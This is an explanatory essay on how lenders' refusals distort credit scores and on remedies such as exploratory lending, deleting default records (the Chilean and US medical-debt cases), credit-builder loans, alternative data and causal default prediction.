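A lender that refuses everyone below a cutoff can't find out whether the cutoff is too high. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank lends to everyone above a starting FICO cutoff, then fits a model to the repayments to decide whom to approve next. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the new decisions were almost useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting cutoffs led to nearly the best possible decisions.

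Kilbertus and colleagues recommend giving every applicant some chance of approval, which researchers call exploration. The bank can still approve everyone it expects to repay and choose a few of the others at random. When it retrains its model, it gives each borrower a weight to make up for the similar applicants it refused:

weight = 1 ÷ chance of approval

Suppose a lender approves all 600 applicants above its cutoff and one in 20 of the 400 below it, which is 20 people. If 14 of them repay, each counts as 20 applicants, so the lender estimates that 280 of the 400 (70%) would repay. With so few loans, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

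If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the 20 trial loans lose as much as 10 repaid loans earn. If 95% of the 600 regular borrowers repay, the lender's profit on them equals the earnings from 450 repaid loans, so the trial costs about 2% of that profit. If 18 of the 20 had repaid, the trial would have made money. If that 90% rate held for all 400, lending to them would raise the lender's annual profit from 450 to 650 times what a repaid loan earns.

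Real trials can go much worse. When the small-loan company Monedo approved applicants at random, about two thirds of them fell three months behind on their payments. Exploration does less harm when a wrong choice has small consequences. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions exploratory lowered the collector's expected score by about 0.5%, but it didn't measure the effect on the cash eventually collected.

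Reject inference avoids these losses because nobody receives a trial loan, but it can't replace the missing outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them, and concludes that the bias the method is meant to correct can't be identified from the data.

### Smaller and safer trials

A lender can limit its losses by exploring only among applicants just below its cutoff. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) set a lower limit on whom the lender will consider and a separate limit on how often it explores. The lender adjusts both as its estimates improve. They prove that this method can correct the lender's estimates if scores in each group have a single peak. People far below the lower limit still get no loans and may have to wait until it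 moves.

The lender can also offer a very small loan or a card with a low limit. The lender then loses less if the borrower defaults but also learns less, because someone who can repay $300 may be unable to repay $10,000. Yang and colleagues find that full-size trial loans correct a lender's estimates faster but cost more under some conditions.

A low limit can create a new problem for the borrower by raising their credit utilization. Denise's first card was a cheap test of this kind, and its $500 limit is why her file shows 60% utilization. The issuer could avoid this by raising the limit after a few months of payments, before other lenders treat the low limit as evidence of risk.

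*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* estimated the longer-run cost by comparing several simulated lenders over 10,000 decisions. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups' approval rates among people who would repay.

| Simulated lender | Average gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 38 points | 625 |
| Explores and tries to close the gap | 3 points | 246 |
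| Does the same, but refuses anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25% | 5 points | 326 |
| Sees every applicant's true outcome and tries to close the gap | 5 points | 157 |

The exploring lender earned 61% less than the profit-maximizing one. Exploration probably explains only part of the difference, because the lender that could see every outcome earned even less. Much of the cost seems to come from lending to more people to close the gap.

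Three other lenders also tried to be fair, but measured the gap in approval rates only among people they had approved. The approval rate in every group was therefore 100%, so the measured gap was always zero while the true gap stayed between 30 and 41 points.

### Is exploration an experiment on borrowers?

Exploration means lending to people the lender considers too risky, which will leave some of them worse off. Kilbertus and colleagues say that making every decision at random would be unacceptable or unethical, and compare it to releasing defendants by a coin flip. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* acknowledges that training a policy on real people may not be feasible when the stakes are high.

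Lenders can reply that applicants asked for the loan and can turn it down, and that wrongly refusing people harms them too. This defense is reasonable only if the borrower understands the risk. A lender that expects a 30% chance of default and doesn't tell the borrower has left out something they would probably want to know.

Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, a trial loan raises a borrower's score on average if she has more than a 67% chance of repaying. In the example above, where 70% repay, the 20 trial borrowers gain 7.5 points on average, but six of them lose 150 points each. The case for exploration is therefore strongest for applicants who would gain on average from a loan that would lose the lender money. The lender doesn't know in advance who they are, so it has good reason to start with small loans to applicants close to the cutoff.

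Exploration also misses people who never apply. A lottery among applicants can't include the discouraged borrowers whom Ladeira studied.

### Deleting old defaults

A regulator can weaken the link between past and future decisions by making credit bureaus delete old records. The main difficulty is that lenders respond by changing what they offer everyone else.

Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers have an old default on file and a 30% risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 10% risk. Ignoring other costs, lenders break even by charging the first group 43% interest and the second 11%. If a regulator deletes the old defaults, lenders can't tell the groups apart, so they charge everyone 16% to cover the average risk of 14%. Some of the safer borrowers may then decide not to borrow, which raises the average risk and the rate further. But if the 43% rate was causing some of the defaults, the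 first group's risk will fall, which reduces the rate everyone pays.

In February 2012, a new law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults, who each had less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in unpaid debts. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but not missed payments to department stores or utility companies.

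*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) studied how lenders and borrowers responded when records were deleted. It used machine learning to forecast default for each bank borrower twice, with and without the deleted records, and compared people whose forecasts changed with people whose forecasts stayed about the same.

| | People who looked safer after deletion | People who looked riskier |
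|---|---|---|
| Those most affected | Poorer people with a default and little borrowing history | Poorer people with no default and little borrowing history |
| Change in forecast risk | −29% | +22% |
| Change in borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |

More people looked riskier than looked safer, and total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, and reached almost 35% within a year. Rates on large loans didn't change, so a general rise in interest rates is an unlikely explanation. Seth Zimmerman, one of the economists, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help."

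The estimates assume that the deletion did not affect people whose forecasts stayed the same. To check this, Liberman and colleagues compared people in that group whose debts were just above and just below the 2.5-million-peso limit, and found no difference in borrowing. One of the economists worked for the Chilean Banking Association, which owns the company that supplied the data, and banks have an interest in keeping access to such records. However, the result fits what economists would expect from a loss of information.

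Deleting default records may have moved the feedback loop from one group to another. Defaults seem to have fallen among people who could borrow more after the deletion and risen among those who could borrow less, though neither change was statistically significant. If the changes were real, some people without a default on file became more likely to default because lenders could no longer distinguish them from people whose defaults had been deleted.

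The benefit was also temporary, because the law deleted existing defaults but let bureaus report new ones. Within three years, the number of people with a reported default had nearly returned to its earlier level. A permanent time limit would help people who default later too, but it could also weaken everyone's reason to repay. Even a one-time deletion can have that effect if people expect another, and Chile had already passed a similar law in 2002.

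Liberman and colleagues estimate that deleting default records increased by 66% the losses that occur because lenders can't tell borrowers apart. The estimate covers only the credit market, so it excludes gains elsewhere, such as the jobs that Swedish borrowers found after their credit bureau deleted their defaults sooner.

### Deleting records that predict little

Deletion should harm other borrowers much less if the deleted records barely help predict risk. One test came in April 2023, when American credit bureaus removed medical debts under $500 that had gone to collection agencies. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, 22.8 million people had at least one such debt removed.

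Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose debts had been just below and just above $500. Deleting the debts reduced the number of medical collections on file by 61%, but the researchers found no benefit over the next two years. They ruled out an average credit score increase of more than about 5.5 points in the first year. They also found no effect on credit limits, late payments or payday borrowing.

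The likely reason is that medical debts add almost nothing to a forecast once a model includes the rest of the credit file. Hospitals and insurers often make billing mistakes, so an unpaid medical bill may be a poor predictor of whether someone repays loans. When Duarte and colleagues removed medical debts of every size from their own scoring model, its accuracy barely changed.

The CFPB found a much larger effect in data from 2012 to 2020, when scores rose by 25 points on average after a medical collection disappeared. But collections can disappear because they are paid or old, and other negative entries may expire at about the same time. The comparison around $500 is better evidence of the effect of deletion itself, though the result may not apply to people with much larger debts. The CFPB wrote a rule to remove those debts from credit reports as well, but a federal court struck it down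 in July 2025.

Regulators therefore face a tradeoff in deciding which records should be deleted. Deleting informative records helps the people who had them but makes similar people look riskier. That harm nearly disappears when the records are uninformative, but the benefit may also be small. PERC (2021), a policy research group, reached a similar conclusion about informative records in a draft summary of its simulations. It estimated that hiding missed payments on active accounts for 12 months would reduce access to credit by 14%, because lenders would have to raise their score cutoff to keep the same default rate.

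Deleting a record could do more good if the record predicts default mainly because lenders charge people more when they see it. Such a record would be less predictive after deletion than it looked before. The Chilean results don't rule this out, but they suggest the effect wasn't strong enough to protect other borrowers.

### Loans that build a record

People can also try to add good entries instead of removing bad ones. In the trial by Burke and colleagues, a credit union in St. Louis set aside $600 for each borrower, who made 12 monthly payments of about $54. The credit union returned $50 after each payment and kept the other $4 as a fee, so a year of reported payments cost the borrower $48.

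The researchers recruited 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. They offered it immediately to a randomly chosen half and told the other half to complete a financial education course of about 50 minutes first. Only six people started the course, and staff often waived it, but the extra step put people off. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken out a loan, compared with 12% of the second. Because the groups were chosen at random, later differences between their credit scores should come from the loan.

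On average, the offer barely changed credit scores (−1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7) and had no clear effect on whether people had a score at all. But after six months, it had raised scores by about 15 points among the third of people who had recently done the least installment borrowing (loans with fixed payments, such as car loans) and lowered them by about 17 points among the third who had done the most.

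Many participants had very little money to spare for an extra payment, and 64% held less than one monthly payment in their credit union accounts. About 40% of those who took the loan made a payment at least 30 days late, so a loan meant to improve someone's credit record could damage it for much longer than the loan lasted.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The offer led only about 18 in every 100 people to take a loan they wouldn't otherwise have taken. If it affected nobody else, the effect on those people would be more than five times the average across everyone offered a loan, or roughly 80 to 95 points in either direction. That seems too large for a $600 loan, so the true effects may be smaller. The difference between the groups was similar after a year, but a broader test found no evidence that the effects differed after 18 months.

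Burke and colleagues suggest that providers check for existing loans before offering a credit-builder loan, and that credit bureaus list credit-builder loans separately. People who chose to take one improved their scores by 11 points more than people who turned it down, even though the loan itself had no average effect. Choosing the loan therefore seems to be a useful signal about a borrower, but lenders can't see that signal if the loan is listed like any other installment loan.

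### New data with old traces

Lenders can also learn about people with little credit history from rent payments, phone bills or bank transactions. Better information could narrow the gap in mortgage approvals that Blattner and Nelson traced partly to noisy scores.

International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a lender might summarize a year of bank transactions. The summary could include average income, how much it varies, how often the account is overdrawn, and how much money is left after essential spending. A self-employed person with uneven income but steady savings might look safer in this summary than on a conventional application. The article quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which concluded in 2024 that such data can significantly improve predictions for underserved groups.

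Measures such as spare cash and bill payments can still reflect earlier lending decisions. Suppose Marcus has $500 left each month before his car payment. With a 9% loan he pays $249 and has $251 left, but with a 24% loan he pays $345 and has $155 left. A lender that looks at his spare cash instead of his credit score will still see 38% less than if he had the cheaper loan. Similarly, someone who was refused a monthly phone contract may use a prepaid plan and have no bills to report.

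It helps to check whether an item would look different if an earlier lender had decided differently. Marcus's overdraft fees might look different, but the timing of his paychecks probably wouldn't. A lender could calculate his spare cash as though he had a standard interest rate, which would remove one trace of the earlier decision. This makes sense only if the new loan would replace the expensive one, because otherwise he still has to make the higher payments.

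New input data also doesn't reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) used bank statements to score small businesses in Malaysia, but trained its model only on applicants a lender had approved. When the researchers scored 264 rejected applicants, the model tended to rate them as risky too, and the researchers took this as support for the model. But none of those applicants had received a loan, so the result doesn't show that they would have defaulted.

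More data can make scores worse. Duarte and colleagues found that medical debts, despite having little predictive value, changed the forecasts for low-income people with short credit histories. An irrelevant detail has more influence when a file contains little else. People who look worse in the new data also lose out, and those who withhold their bank records could face suspicion if most other applicants share theirs.

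### Predicting default on better terms

Scorers can also judge their scores on forecast accuracy instead of how well they rank borrowers. This would remove the reward for self-fulfilling defaults that Duarte and Fonseca identified, but forecasts can also become more accurate when a very risky group defaults more often.

A bigger change would be to predict whether someone would default on a cheaper loan. *Causal Inference in Credit Scoring* distinguishes an applicant's probability of default from the effect of a lending decision on her. A conventional score estimates that probability under whatever terms past lenders offered.

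Suppose Marcus and Nadia each want to borrow $1,000 for a year, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing.

| | Marcus | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of default at 24% interest | 25% | 25% |
| Risk of default at 9% interest | 5% | 23% |
| Lender's expected profit at 24% | −$70 | −$70 |
| Lender's expected profit at 9% | $36 | −$161 |

A lender that knows only Marcus's and Nadia's risk of default at a 24% interest rate would refuse them both. If it also knew their risk at 9%, it would offer Marcus a loan at that rate, and both he and the lender would gain. Nadia would still be refused, and even a loan at 9% would probably leave her worse off.

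The study by Purnanandam and Wirth that Public Citizen summarized supports the idea behind this remedy but doesn't show how many people are like Marcus. Karlan and Zinman's South African trial found only fairly weak evidence that higher rates cause default.

To find out whether high interest rates themselves cause defaults, a lender would have to randomly offer different rates to similar people, because it can observe each borrower at only one rate. It would earn less interest from people who received a lower rate but would have repaid at the higher one. This would be easier to defend than lending to people the lender expects to default, because a lower rate is unlikely to harm the borrower.

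A lender can also change its objective without estimating the effects of different loan terms. Fang and colleagues penalized a model when refused applicants in one group needed more effort to qualify than those in another, and derived a limit on how much the penalty could change the risk of the lender's loans. The penalty could help some people qualify later, but it doesn't reduce defaults caused by high interest rates.

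### Keeping scores out of other decisions

Limits on using credit scores outside lending stop a low score from raising someone's living costs or keeping them out of work. The Lund Report's *Medical debt is disappearing from Americans’ credit reports, lifting scores* (2023) describes Kayce Atencio, who said he could not rent an apartment because medical debt had hurt his credit. A rule against using medical debt in rental decisions would have addressed that problem directly, even if removing the debt from credit reports had no effect on lending.

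A broader ban would have less predictable effects. Landlords who can't see credit reports might ask for larger deposits or rely more on applicants' income. This could harm some of the people the ban was meant to protect, as bans on employers' credit checks seem to have done. Removing only the records that have little to do with paying rent would give landlords less reason to look for substitutes.

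### The remedies compared

Exploration and credit-builder loans add information, so they can correct lenders' mistakes about who is risky. Deletion and limits on secondary use withhold information. They can help people who really are risky, but they are more likely to leave other applicants worse off.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Best evidence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Refusals leave lenders without repayment data | In a simulation, the approval gap was 3 points instead of 38, but profit was 61% lower | Lenders, and trial borrowers who default |
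| Deleting informative records | Old defaults affect new decisions | In Chile, borrowing rose 11.8% for people who looked safer and fell 6.4% for those who looked riskier | Mostly poorer people without defaults |
| Deleting uninformative records | Irrelevant debts affect new decisions | No detectable benefit from removing small US medical debts | Possibly debt collectors, who lose a way to press for payment |
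| Credit-builder loans | People without credit can't build a record | No average effect in a randomized trial; about 15 points up or 17 down after six months, depending on existing loans | Borrowers who fall behind, and their other lenders |
| Rent, phone and bank data | Thin files make scores noisy | Better predictions, but little evidence on long-term effects | People who look worse in the new data or don't want to share it |
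| Predicting default on cheaper loans | High prices cause defaults | Indirect: changes in scores alone can affect default | Lenders that test lower rates |
| Limits on secondary use | Low scores affect housing, insurance and jobs | Mixed results from bans on employers' credit checks | Applicants whose good credit would have helped them |
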